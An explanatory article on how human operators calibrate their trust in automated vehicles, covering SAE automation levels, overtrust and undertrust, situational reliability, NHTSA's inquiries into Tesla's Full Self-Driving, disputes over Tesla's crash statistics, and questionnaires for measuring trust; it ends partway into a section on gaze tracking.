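# Trust Calibration Between a Human Operator and an Autonomous Vehicle

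## What calibrated trust means and who the operator is

Trust calibration is the process by which an operator adjusts their trust in an automated vehicle to match what the vehicle can do. The operator is the person responsible for supervising, assisting or instructing the vehicle, such as someone behind the wheel, a worker in an operations centre who answers calls from driverless taxis, or a drone pilot. An operator who trusts the vehicle too much may fail to step in when it makes a dangerous mistake, while one who trusts it too little may interrupt it when it is driving well or leave the automation switched off. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have worked on this problem since the 1980s, well before carmakers sold cars that steer themselves.

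Suppose a commuter's car steers and controls its speed on the motorway while she watches the road. On Monday she follows a lorry off at her usual exit. The lorry brakes for the bend in the slip road, her car slows to keep its distance, and she gets round without touching a pedal. On Tuesday the lorry stays on the motorway. Her car now has nothing in front of it, so just before the bend, where she expected it to slow down, it starts to accelerate towards the 120 km/h she set earlier. Carsten and Martens (2018), in *How can humans understand their automated cars?*, list this kind of acceleration before a motorway exit curve among the surprises that automated cars give their drivers. They add that a driver may have seen the system cope with the same curve earlier, but only because a vehicle in front had slowed for it.

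The commuter needs to know, early enough to brake, that on Monday her car slowed for the lorry and not for the bend. The car's designers need to know that she expects it to slow, and whether her eyes are on the road and her hands near the wheel. An expectation model represents what the operator thinks the vehicle will or should do. Designers can work from one on paper or build one into the vehicle. Without one, Carsten and Martens warn, a system may depend on a person to notice something they have no reason to look for.

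### What each operator can see and do

How much time the operator has depends on how driving is divided between the person and the system. The industry classifies this division on a scale from the standards body SAE International, and *SAE J3016 (SEP2026)* (2026) is the current edition. Level 0 is driving without automation. At Level 1 the system supports the driver with steering or speed, and at Level 2 with both, but the driver must supervise continually and step in when needed. At Level 3 the system does all the driving under defined conditions, and a person must drive after an alert or an evident malfunction. Level 4 is also limited to defined conditions, but nobody has to take over to keep the risk down. Level 5 has no such restriction on conditions. The levels assign roles rather than describe conduct, so a driver who stops watching the road at Level 2 is still responsible for supervising.

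The commuter is a supervising driver at Level 2. She has the best view of any operator, through her own windscreen, and the most direct means of acting. But she isn't guaranteed a warning when the automation fails, and the time she has to respond depends on the road. Carsten and Martens describe Level 2 systems that hold the lane well on a straight and fail on entering a curve, and some cars of the time dropped out of automated steering with only a change in an icon's colour to alert the driver.

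A driver at Level 3 may look away from the road but must be ready for a takeover, which means resuming control when the vehicle requests it. Under the previous edition of the standard, SAE International's *J3016* (2021), the system keeps driving for "at least several seconds" after the request, while the driver looks up, works out what is happening and acts. Carsten and Martens call the line between Levels 2 and 3 "highly tenuous" because they question how somebody who has not been watching the road is supposed to know what it now requires. Few drivers currently have this role. According to S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026), BMW is dropping its Level 3 system from the revised 7 Series and Mercedes-Benz looks likely to do the same with the S-Class and EQS, while hands-free Level 2 systems are spreading. Liability helps explain this shift, because the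 manufacturer carries it at Level 3 and the driver carries it at Level 2. As a result, the most common operator of an automated car is a Level 2 driver, who gets the least warning.

Remote assistance is used in driverless operation, at Level 4 and above. A remote assistant gives a vehicle information or advice, for instance about a blocked street, but does not steer it. SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), an interview about the standard, counts separate terms for remote assistance and remote driving among the more important changes of that year. The assistant sees only what the vehicle transmits, but is under less time pressure because a Level 4 vehicle must be able to reach a safe state unaided, for example by switching on its hazard lights and parking on the shoulder. A slow answer may therefore leave a lane blocked, whereas a slow reaction from a Level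 2 driver could cause a crash. A wrong answer can still do harm. Training is only now becoming uniform. In August, the industry's Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC, 2026) published a common baseline for teaching, qualifying and assessing remote assistants.

Drone operators also work through a screen, and often have a second task, such as searching the camera picture. *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation* (Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues, 2021) modelled the decisions of people who could call on an automated assistant for that visual search. An operator with such an assistant must judge it as well as the aircraft. An operator with several things to look after must also divide their time among them. According to the University of Michigan's *Supporting Trust Calibration and Attention Management in Human-Machine Teams*, an operator who trusts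 a machine too much leaves it unattended for too long, and one who trusts it too little spends time watching it that other tasks need.

### Trust, reliance and the ways they go wrong

To calibrate trust, Muir wrote in 1987, a supervisor must learn to "set his trust to a level corresponding to" the machine's trustworthiness and then use the machine accordingly (quoted in Cancro, Pan and Foulds, 2022, *Tell Me Something That Will Help Me Trust You*). Trustworthiness is how reliably the vehicle does what is needed in a given situation, whereas trust is an attitude the operator holds. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), the review that supplies most of the field's vocabulary, defines trust as the attitude that an agent (a person or a machine) will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and that person has something to lose.

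Reliance is a behaviour, namely whether the operator leaves the vehicle in charge. Lee and See distinguish it from trust using a chain borrowed from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent that last step. An operator may trust the automation but have no time to engage it, and workload or confidence in one's own driving can influence the decision in either direction. A takeover alone is therefore weak evidence of distrust, which is one reason researchers also give operators questionnaires.

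Trust is calibrated when it matches trustworthiness. Overtrust is more trust than the vehicle's capability warrants, and undertrust (Lee and See write "distrust") is less. Calibrated trust need not be high. Carsten and Martens observe that a driver can have perfectly calibrated trust in a very unreliable system by trusting it very little, though few people would then want to use it. *How Much Trust is Enough?* (Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues, 2026) even treats the answer "I trust it completely" as a possible sign of overtrust.

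Trust that matches capability on average is not enough, and Lee and See add two further properties. One is resolution, which is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Resolution is poor if a car's competence ranges from excellent to hopeless but its driver's trust only varies between "fairly good" and "good". Robohub's *Building better trust between humans and machines* reports an experiment by Yang and Hölttä-Otto that produced this pattern. Participants memorised images and then picked them out of a pool of similar ones with the help of an automated aid, which was very reliable for some people and unreliable for others. They tended to undertrust the reliable aid and overtrust the unreliable one.

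Specificity is how closely trust attaches to one part of the system or to one moment. With functional specificity, the commuter trusts the car to keep its lane and does not trust it to choose a speed for a bend. With temporal specificity, her trust drops when the lorry pulls away, because the car's ability to get round the bend has just dropped. She may be right about how often her car copes over a month and still lack both kinds of specificity. Cancro and colleagues make the same point about test results. A supervisor who knows that a system scored 99% accuracy still can't tell whether the present case is the one in a hundred, or even whether it resembles the cases in the test.

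Lee and See name three bases for trust: performance (what the automation does), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers built it for). Monday's drive misled her because it gave her a good record of performance but no knowledge of process. If she had known that the speed control followed the vehicle ahead, she could have used Monday's drive to predict Tuesday's.

In a 1997 article, Parasuraman and Riley named the errors of reliance on automation. Misuse is overreliance, which can lead to monitoring failures or biased decisions. Disuse is neglect or underuse, which they attribute mainly to false alarms. Lee and See give examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene after the automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost their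 benefits. Overtrust tends to lead to misuse and undertrust to disuse, but not always, because people's attitudes don't fully determine their behaviour. Parasuraman and Riley also use the term abuse for when designers automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance, leaving the operator with whatever tasks the machine does not do.

### Expected actions and safe actions

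Surprise and danger vary independently, since the operator may expect an unsafe planned action or be surprised by a safe one. The commuter was both surprised and in danger on Tuesday, which makes the two easy to confuse.

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Expected by the operator | The car slows behind a queue that the driver can see. She leaves it in charge, rightly. | The car holds its lane and speed towards a broken-down trailer that its sensors have missed. The driver, looking elsewhere, feels nothing unusual and does nothing. |
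| Unexpected by the operator | The car brakes on a road that looks clear, because a vehicle two places ahead is braking. The driver overrides it, needlessly. | The car accelerates into the bend once the lorry has gone. The driver is startled and brakes, if she has time. |

In October 2025, a Changan Qiyuan A07 with its driving assistance engaged hit a semi-trailer stalled in its lane on an expressway in Jiangxi Province, killing a family of three. City News Service's *New China Standards on Smart Driving Focus on Safety, Liability* reports that the driver's hands had been off the wheel for about 13 seconds and that the car failed to detect the trailer. Until the last moments, a car in that position drives as it has for the whole journey. Official investigators named over-reliance and distraction as primary causes.

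Operators are least likely to stop an unsafe action when they expect it. This claim rests more on how supervision works than on crash counts. An operator may step in after seeing a hazard on the road or noticing that the vehicle is not behaving as it should. When the vehicle does what the operator expects, only seeing the hazard can prompt them to act. Safety then depends on the operator watching the road, a habit that good automation weakens. In a simulator study that Carsten and Martens describe, drivers who were free to do as they liked watched a video for 43% of their motorway time while the car handled both steering and speed. Had the driver in Jiangxi been watching, he would have seen the trailer, expected the car to brake, and noticed in time to act that it was not braking.

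Even an attentive driver will not catch every mistake the car makes. A car may pass a parked van at 50 km/h with half a metre to spare while a child stands behind the van. The driver would have done the same, so neither can correct the other's mistake.

The exception is an operator who predicts an unsafe action and knows it is unsafe. For example, a driver who has learned that her car runs wide on a certain bend takes over before she reaches it. The danger in the top right-hand cell comes from actions the operator both expects and accepts, so it matters whether "expected" means what the vehicle will do or what it should do.

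Unexpected but safe actions produce the opposite error, an unnecessary takeover. Carsten and Martens distinguish surprises in which the car fails to do what the driver expects, such as moving off with the queue, from those in which it does something the driver does not expect. They consider the second kind more dangerous because it startles the driver and may provoke an abrupt response. The driver usually cannot tell at the time whether the car has detected something or made an error, so taking over is the cautious choice. In simulator work by Miller and colleagues, which Carsten and Martens summarise, many participants intervened in situations they had said the car could handle, while others did not intervene in situations they had said it could not. Cancro and colleagues call these errors "bad intervention" and "missed intervention".

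How much an operator learns about safety when the vehicle does as expected depends on whether she notices the hazards its sensors miss. Suppose, as an invented example, that a car plans 1,000 manoeuvres, of which 10 are unsafe, and that its driver expects 95% of the safe ones. If she sees hazards well, she might expect only 2 of the unsafe ones. About 0.2% of the manoeuvres she expects are then unsafe, compared with 1% overall, so a match with her expectation is some evidence of safety. If she instead misses the same hazards as the sensors and expects unsafe manoeuvres as often as safe ones, 1% of the manoeuvres she expects are unsafe, so a match is no evidence of safety. Taking over at every surprise would interrupt about 50 safe manoeuvres in either case, but it would also stop 8 unsafe ones in the first case and hardly any in the second.

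A match between what the operator expects and what the vehicle does is therefore evidence that the operator can predict the vehicle. It is evidence of safety only to the extent that the operator is less likely to expect unsafe actions than safe ones, which depends on the operator's own view of the road. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) treat understanding a system well enough to predict it and the system's ability to do its task correctly as separate stages of trust. Carsten and Martens define trust partly as confidence that the system will act as the driver expects, but they add that the system must also benefit the driver, since a driver can correctly expect a system to work badly.

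Designers can use planning methods that score a plan by how close it comes to what the operator expects, and a vehicle that uses one will cause fewer needless takeovers. But if the plan is unsafe and nobody has checked it against the road, making it more predictable removes the surprise that might have made the driver brake. In the table, the plan moves from the bottom right-hand cell to the top right-hand one.

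## Finding out where the vehicle is reliable and where it is not

No one can judge whether the commuter overtrusts her car on the slip road without first finding out how well the car handles slip roads.

### Reliability by situation

Engineers begin with the conditions a system is meant for. SAE J3016 calls these the operational design domain, which can cover types of road, speeds, weather, times of day and traffic. The domain of the commuter's car might be motorways with clear lane markings, in dry weather and daylight, excluding exit slip roads. Her car therefore left its domain on Tuesday when it left the motorway with the automation still on. She needs to know where the domain ends to decide when the automation is appropriate.

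The domain defines where a system should work, but not how well it works there. Measuring that requires a separate figure for each combination of road, weather, light and manoeuvre. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) asked Tesla for figures of this kind on Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, its Level 2 system. They included the greatest distance at which the system detects an object in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, and the greatest distance at which it can classify one. These distances help determine when an operator can rely on the car. At 120 km/h, hard braking takes about 80 metres, so a car that detects a stopped lorry at 200 metres in clear air but at 50 metres in glare can stop in time only in clear air.

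A single average hides these differences. Suppose, with invented figures, that a car makes ten critical failures in 10,000 miles, meaning errors that would cause a crash if the driver did nothing. On average it fails once per 1,000 miles. But nine of the failures happened in the 500 miles it drove into low sun, about one every 56 miles, and only one happened in the other 9,500 miles, which it drove in clear conditions. A driver whose trust matches the average trusts the car too little in clear conditions and far too much in low sun. The average also depends on where and when people drive. Someone who drives a quarter of her miles into low sun would meet a failure about every 220 miles in the same car.

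A vehicle's reliability varies as much with the manoeuvre as with the weather. In July 2026 the Belgian road safety group Johanna.be drove about 400 km in and around Brussels with FSD engaged. Amar Ujala's *टेस्ला की FSD तकनीक पर उठे सवाल* (2026) reports that the car was careful around pedestrians and cyclists and several times gave way to them. It also tried to overtake cyclists on streets where overtaking is forbidden, and averaged 44 km/h in 30 km/h zones. Three days of driving by an advocacy group can't establish failure rates, but a driver who saw the car give way to a pedestrian would have learned little about how fast it would drive in the next street.

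### What a driver can learn from experience

Most drivers judge a car by how it has driven for them, but they may not have driven it far enough to see rare failures. If failures occur independently and at a steady average rate, the chance of seeing none over a distance *d* is e^(−d/m), where *m* is the average distance between failures. A driver who covers 900 miles a month in a car that fails on average once per 1,000 miles has a chance of e^(−0.9), or 41%, of seeing no failure that month. If the car fails on average once per 10,000 miles, the chance is e^(−0.09), or 91%.

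| Distance driven | Chance of no failure, at one per 1,000 miles | Chance of no failure, at one per 10,000 miles |
|---|---|---|
| 900 miles (one month) | 41% | 91% |
| 5,400 miles (six months) | 0.5% | 58% |
| 10,800 miles (one year) | 0.002% | 34% |
| 32,400 miles (three years) | practically nil | 4% |

A month without a failure is only about 2.2 times as likely in the better car as in the worse one, so it is weak evidence of which car the driver has. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, she would need to drive about 3,000 miles in the worse car, or about 30,000 miles in the better one, which is nearly three years of driving for her. Drivers of identical cars will also see different numbers of failures by chance. Of 100 people who each drive 900 miles in a car that fails once per 1,000, about 41 will see no failure and 23 will see two or more. These two groups have good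 reason to trust the car differently, even though it is equally trustworthy for both.

Real failures don't come at a steady rate, which makes reliability harder to judge from experience. In the invented car above, someone could drive all summer in clear conditions with a 91% chance each month of seeing no failures. Her first 100 miles into low winter sun would then bring nearly two failures on average. Her summer record was accurate for clear conditions but didn't measure how the car performs in low sun.

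### Where better evidence comes from

Designers and regulators can pool evidence that no single driver has. Simulation lets engineers run the commuter's bend thousands of times, with and without the lorry, and move the sun a few degrees between runs. No other source of evidence supplies rare situations on demand without putting anyone at risk. But engineers have to know what to simulate and reproduce it accurately. If the simulated camera is less affected by glare than the real one, the car will pass a test in simulation that it would fail on the road.

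Takeover logs come from real roads, and takeovers are far more common than crashes. But each takeover depends on the driver's judgement as well as the car's. Of the roughly 58 takeovers by the sharp-eyed driver in the earlier example, only 8 would involve an unsafe plan, and the 2 unsafe plans she accepted would not appear in the log at all. Engineers can check whether each takeover was needed by simulating what would have happened without it, but the result depends on how accurate the simulation is. A falling takeover rate may mean that the car has improved or that its drivers have stopped watching.

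Crash reports are the strongest evidence that something went wrong. NHTSA's Standing General Order of 2021 requires manufacturers to report certain crashes that involve driver assistance or automated driving. Calculating a failure rate from these reports also requires the distance driven, so in *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) NHTSA demanded Tesla's monthly mileage with FSD engaged and not engaged. The reports can also be late or incomplete. In *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), NHTSA told Tesla that it had found numerous reports submitted several months or more after the crashes. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, describes two cases in which Teslas with driver assistance engaged were stationary in live traffic lanes, for reasons that Tesla redacted.

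Crashes are also too rare to show how reliable a car is in each situation. Four road types, four kinds of weather, three levels of light and six manoeuvres make 288 combinations. A car would have to drive about 15 million miles without a crash in one combination to show, with 95% confidence, that it crashes there less than once per 5 million miles. Tesla's *Article 39*, a dashboard of evidence for exemption requests, puts FSD's mileage for 2025 at nearly 2 billion. That averages about 7 million miles per combination, and some combinations get fewer because the miles are not spread evenly.

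The vehicle's own confidence is the only one of these sources that can provide information about the present moment. Driving software can attach a score to what it detects, and a separate check can alert the driver when the score falls or the camera image deteriorates. Whoever sets the threshold for these alerts has to trade false alarms against missed warnings. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the camera image is poor in 100 of 10,000 minutes of driving. With a sensitive threshold, the check might catch 90 of the bad minutes but raise 500 false alarms, so only about 15% of its alerts would be right. With a stricter one, it might raise 20 false alarms but catch only 60 bad minutes, leaving the driver without a warning in the other 40. False alarms matter because, as Parasuraman and Riley argued, they lead people to abandon automation.

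A confidence score is useful only if it falls when performance falls. Software trained on few foggy roads may give a high score to a wrong reading of one, and a camera blinded by glare may produce an image that looks like empty road. The vehicle's confidence therefore needs checking against the other three sources, especially in conditions where its sensors are weakest.

### Full Self-Driving in poor visibility

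NHTSA's longest-running inquiry into FSD concerns this kind of failure. In October 2024, after four reported crashes, the agency opened a preliminary evaluation to look into whether a defect may exist. By the time it closed the evaluation on 18 March 2026, it had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) traces the problem to Tesla's move from cameras and radar to cameras alone, which began in mid-2021. Tesla then added a "degradation detection system" to detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver.

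In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system that checks the cameras failed to detect common conditions such as glare and airborne dust, or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar surroundings, and in each of those FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The cameras missed the obstacle and the system failed to detect that they were impaired, so a driver who was waiting for a warning would have had almost no time to act.

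Tesla began work on an update on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened the previous November. Tesla concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. NHTSA is not satisfied that the update solves the problem, and it is concerned about both the original system and the later one. It therefore upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis of an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and added six recent incidents. NHTSA also suspects that crashes are undercounted, because Tesla said that limits in its data and labelling kept it from uniformly identifying all crashes with FSD engaged.

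In its letter of 2 July 2026, NHTSA addressed drivers' beliefs as well as the cameras. It said that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for stepping in. The agency listed public statements and asked Tesla whether each was accurate. In one, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote that FSD "can operate in all conditions", in reply to a post that described its problems with fog, rain and direct sunlight. Anyone who believed him would think that the system's operational design domain had no weather or light limits. NHTSA also asked how closely owners' expectations of FSD in poor visibility match what it can do, in effect asking whether their trust is calibrated in that situation.

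The letter also asks about the threshold problem. NHTSA requested the confidence value that triggers each alert, counts of correct and false detections, and any trade-offs Tesla had observed when it reduced false braking. It also asked why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended Tesla's deadline to 23 September for eight of its answers, including those on alert thresholds and false braking.

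The public can see little of this evidence. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* found that nearly all of the 55 documents on the inquiry's page were fully redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction. An engineering analysis can end with a recall or with no finding of a defect. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, written after a crash in October 2026, describes the inquiry as still under way, and NHTSA appears not to have closed it or ordered a recall since.

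### Red lights and wrong-way driving

NHTSA opened a second inquiry on 7 October 2025, this one into FSD's traffic violations. *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) covers an estimated 2,882,566 vehicles and 58 incidents, 14 of them crashes, with 23 people injured and none killed. In six of the crashes, a Tesla ran a red light and collided with other vehicles at the junction, in at least some cases after first coming to a complete stop. Other reports describe cars that entered the opposing lane during or after a turn, crossed double yellow lines, or tried to turn into a road past wrong-way signs.

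Drivers could often see these failures but had little time to respond. A driver whose car has stopped at a red light has good reason to think that it has recognised the light. If it then pulls away, she has to notice, understand what is happening and brake before the car reaches the crossing traffic. Some drivers complained that FSD gave no warning of what it was about to do. NHTSA is therefore examining whether drivers can supervise FSD at all when it acts unexpectedly, and in its December letter it asked Tesla to assess, for each crash, whether an attentive driver could have intervened. If an attentive driver could not have, better calibrated trust would help only a driver who knew beforehand not to use FSD at that kind of junction.

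Reliability can vary from one junction to the next. Several of the incidents occurred at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, which suggested to NHTSA that the fault might be repeatable. The agency understands that Tesla has since dealt with the problem there. A driver who passed through that intersection every day could have learned to expect the fault, but she would not have known what to expect elsewhere. After the fix, her caution at that intersection would have been out of date.

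By December 2025 the agency had 62 complaints, 14 manufacturer reports and 4 media reports, a total of 80, up from the original 58. More reports do not prove that the failures became more frequent, since publicity about an inquiry can prompt complaints. Tesla's reply was due on 19 January 2026. Electrek (2026) reports that Tesla received a five-week extension and requested a second the day before the new deadline. NHTSA granted more time on 20 March, according to its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026). The inquiry seems to have remained a preliminary evaluation since then, with no announced upgrade or closure.

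### The dispute over Tesla's safety figures

Tesla's own statistics are much more favourable. Electrek quotes the company's figure of one major collision per 5.3 million miles with FSD engaged, against one per 660,000 miles for the average US driver. By these figures, FSD goes about eight times as far between major collisions. A person who drives 900 miles a month would need about 490 years to cover 5.3 million miles, so no driver could check the claim against their own experience.

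The size of FSD's safety advantage depends on which cars it is compared with. Koopman, in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, points out that Tesla's US average represents cars more than 12 years old, and he dismisses the company's report as marketing rather than serious safety analysis. Newer cars have protections that older ones lack, whoever or whatever is driving. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* gives one major collision per 2.2 million miles for Teslas that people drove manually with active safety features such as automatic emergency braking. Compared with those cars, FSD's advantage falls from eightfold to about 2.4-fold.

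The definition of a crash is also in dispute. *Tesla Allegedly Showed Misleading Data to Get Full Self-Driving Approved* (Landes) describes a June 2026 Reuters investigation, which found that Tesla had compared different categories of crash and that this inflated its claim that FSD is seven times safer by a factor of roughly three. Ten of the eleven researchers in that investigation called Tesla's analysis marketing. Tesla acknowledges that differences in reporting may skew the US average in either direction, and cites an estimate that 60% of crashes with only property damage and 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. It still maintains that FSD improves safety. In a request published by Senator Markey's office, lawmakers asked NHTSA to state by 7 July 2026 whether it had independently evaluated the claims that FSD is seven or ten times safer.

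Some of Tesla's newer figures address part of the criticism. zecar reports the company's European comparison, in which FSD had 5.2 times fewer collisions than manual driving in the same countries over the same period. EVwire gives North American results by road type for 2025, with major collisions lower by 44.7% on highways, 68.8% on arterial roads, 49.6% on urban roads and 40.3% on local streets. These results come closer to showing reliability by situation, and the benefit varies with the road. But each road type still combines driving at noon and sunset, in clear air and fog. Drivers also choose when to engage the system, so if they switch it off in bad weather, the harder miles are counted as manual driving.

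Tesla also reports 74–84% fewer activations of automatic emergency braking with FSD than in manual driving. The drop may reflect fewer emergencies, but the count can leave out the failures examined in the visibility inquiry, because a car that never detects the vehicle ahead will not brake for it.

All of these collision figures describe the car and its supervising driver together. When FSD makes a critical error and the driver brakes in time, the statistics record no collision. The figures may show that supervised driving is safer than manual driving, which matters to a buyer or a regulator, but they do not measure how often the car would have crashed without the driver's intervention. A driver who read the 5.3 million mile figure as a measure of the car's own reliability might conclude that she could stop watching the road, although the figure came from cars whose drivers were supposed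 to be watching it.

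## Measuring how much the operator trusts the vehicle

To judge whether the commuter overtrusts her car on slip roads, researchers need to know both how well it handles them and how much she trusts it there. They can't observe trust directly, but they can ask her about it, watch what she does, or record how her body reacts. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 89% of publications measuring trust in AI use questionnaires.

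### Disposition, experience and situation

*Trust in automated vehicles* (Walker, Forster and colleagues, 2023) starts from a model by Hoff and Bashir that divides trust into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation. Learned trust comes from experience with a particular system. Situational trust applies to a particular moment, such as overtaking in the rain. A commuter may trust automation in general and her own car in particular but still doubt the car on a slip road, and researchers who ask only about the first two layers will miss that doubt.

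Before participants meet the vehicle, researchers measure their general disposition to trust machines, using statements such as "My tendency to trust machines is high". The score lets researchers distinguish trust in a particular car from a tendency to trust any car. McGrath, Lack and colleagues, in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, gave a six-item scale of this kind to 270 people, 90 of whom then read about a self-driving car. Among those who read that the car had performed well, disposition correlated with trust in the car at 0.67, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Among those who read that it had performed badly, the correlation was 0.15. Their tendency to trust other people had little relationship with their trust in the car. *Measuring the Propensity to Trust in Automated Technology* (2024) offers a short scale for the same disposition, developed with 669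 people.

### Questionnaires about one system

Muir developed one of the oldest scales for measuring trust in a machine, working with Moray to study operators of a simulated industrial process. Operators rate the machine on qualities such as predictability (how well they can tell what it will do), dependability (how far they can count on it) and faith (how sure they are that it will cope with conditions they have not yet seen). In the model behind the scale, trust consists of six such qualities.

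Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998), in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*, objected that questionnaires like Muir's rested on theory rather than evidence about what people mean by trust. Muir had taken predictability, dependability and faith from a study of close personal relationships. Adding up ratings of these three qualities also gives a driver a higher trust score if she can predict her car's mistakes.

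Jian, Bisantz and Drury built their own trust scale from words and published it in a journal in 2000. Seven graduate students of linguistics or English first judged which words related to trust. Then 120 people rated how closely 96 of the words related to trust or distrust, and further participants compared 30 of them in pairs. The researchers grouped the words by similarity and turned each group into a statement. "Cruel" and "harm", for example, became a statement that the system's action will have a harmful outcome. The scale has 12 statements, each rated from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Five express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am wary of the system", and seven express trust, such as "The system is dependable". Researchers usually score the scale by reversing the five distrust answers and averaging all twelve.

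This scale became the field's standard before anyone had tested it thoroughly. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019), in *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’?*, found that it skews answers towards positive ratings, and that at least 100 reports had used it unaltered. A likely cause is that all five distrust statements come first. A driver who has just denied that her car is deceptive, underhanded and harmful may feel she has to keep rating it favourably. Researchers can avoid this by shuffling the statements for each person. The bias matters less when they compare two displays using the same questionnaire than when they treat a high score as a sign of overtrust.

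Researchers also disagree about whether the scale should produce one score or two. Scharowski and colleagues showed 1,485 people videos of automated cars and chatbots that performed well or badly. In one video, a car appeared not to slow for a pedestrian at a crossing. The average trust rating was 4.10 for the car that drove safely and 2.06 for the one that did not, while distrust rose from 2.90 to 4.95, so ratings on the scale do change when a car drives dangerously. A statistical model with separate factors for trust and distrust fitted the answers better than a model with a single factor, but it still missed one of the researchers' criteria for a good fit. Trust and distrust correlated at −0.70. Jian and colleagues had found a correlation of −0.95 and concluded that the two were opposites, but they had correlated average ratings of words, which smooths out differences between people.

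Two hypothetical drivers show how a single score can hide different attitudes. One has used her car for a year, trusts it on motorways and is wary of it elsewhere. She answers 6 to every trust statement and 6 to every distrust statement. The other has barely used his car and has little reason to trust or distrust it, so his answers average 3 for trust and 1.8 for distrust. Reversing the distrust answers and averaging all the answers gives both drivers a score of 4.3. Scharowski and colleagues therefore advise researchers to average the two groups of statements separately. Walker and colleagues point to a rival explanation, which Scharowski and colleagues also acknowledge, that people may simply respond differently to negatively worded statements, regardless of content. Until this is resolved, researchers can report two scores without losing anything, since anyone can still combine them.

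Körber's 2019 scale covers more topics. The HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025) lists its 19 statements. Some concern competence ("The system is capable of interpreting situations correctly") or predictability ("The system reacts unpredictably", where agreement counts against trust). Others concern the developers' intentions, experience with similar systems, and attitudes to automation in general, such as "One should be careful with unfamiliar automated systems". Only a few, such as "I trust the system", express trust directly.

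Averaging all 19 statements in Körber's scale would mix a driver's general disposition to trust with her judgement of this vehicle, and her score could rise because she had once owned a similar car. It is better to score each topic separately. Expert reviewers at the HRI Scale Database gave Körber's scale 62% on a checklist of good practice in building scales, noting that Körber added two statements after finishing his analysis. They gave the Jian scale 46%, partly because the original paper reported no test of the finished scale's reliability or validity.

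### Questions about one situation

None of these scales can isolate a driver's trust in a single situation, such as the slip road. *Development and validation of the situational trust scale for automated driving (STS-AD)* (Holthausen, 2020) presents a scale designed to do this. Immediately after a situation, drivers rate six statements from 1 (fully disagree) to 7 (fully agree), covering matters such as how risky it was and whether the car reacted appropriately. Holthausen tested the scale with videos and then in a driving simulator, and found that situational trust was separable from general trust.

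Situational trust and the trust half of the Jian scale were harder to separate in Scharowski and colleagues' data, where they correlated at 0.85 across cars and chatbots. But participants had seen each system in only one video, so they judged the system and the situation on almost the same evidence. A driver who has been through a dozen different situations has more reason to answer the two questionnaires differently.

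A single question can be enough to measure an operator's trust. Walker, Steinke and colleagues (2020), in *Do engineer perceptions about automated vehicles match user trust?*, showed 62 people nine urban scenes in a simulator. They paused each scene just before the car faced a difficult situation and asked participants to rate, from one to five, how sure they were that the car could handle it. The car had no track record yet, so they compared the answers with reliability estimates from three of its engineers. By that standard, participants trusted the car too little in three scenes, including a pedestrian crossing, and too much in two, including a junction.

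The same participants filled in a seven-statement version of the Jian scale before and after the session. Their average rose from 4.13 to 4.36, although they had not seen the car complete any of the nine scenes. Time in the simulator had made them more trusting in general, but the general score did not reflect their responses at the junction.

Researchers need to repeat their questions because trust changes. Kraus et al. (2019), in *The more you know*, found that takeovers and malfunctions temporarily lowered drivers' trust, which recovered as the car drove on without errors. In a road study by Beggiato and colleagues, described by Walker and colleagues, 15 people drove the same route ten times over two months with adaptive cruise control. Their trust rose steeply after the first drive and levelled off after the fifth, so a study with only one drive would have measured trust before it stabilised.

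Questions that are asked often have to be short. McGrath and colleagues cut the Jian scale to three statements: the user is confident in the system, the system is reliable, and the user can trust it. The short form distinguished good systems from bad ones at least as sharply as the full scale, but they tested it using descriptions of a virtual assistant, not with people being driven.

Scores from these questionnaires are easier to compare than to interpret. Beltrão and colleagues tried to match scores on a disposition scale to verbal descriptions. They surveyed 938 people about facial recognition and also asked each person to choose one of seven descriptions of their trust. The scores differed reliably between groups in both surveys only after the researchers merged the seven descriptions into four. Even then, a label such as "mostly trusts it" doesn't show whether the system deserves that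 much trust.

### Where the driver looks and what else she does

Cameras can record a driver's gaze continuously, without interrupting the drive as questions do. Researchers measure the share of time the driver's eyes are on the road, how often she looks up from another task, or how long each glance away from the road lasts. They reason that a driver who trusts the car checks it less.

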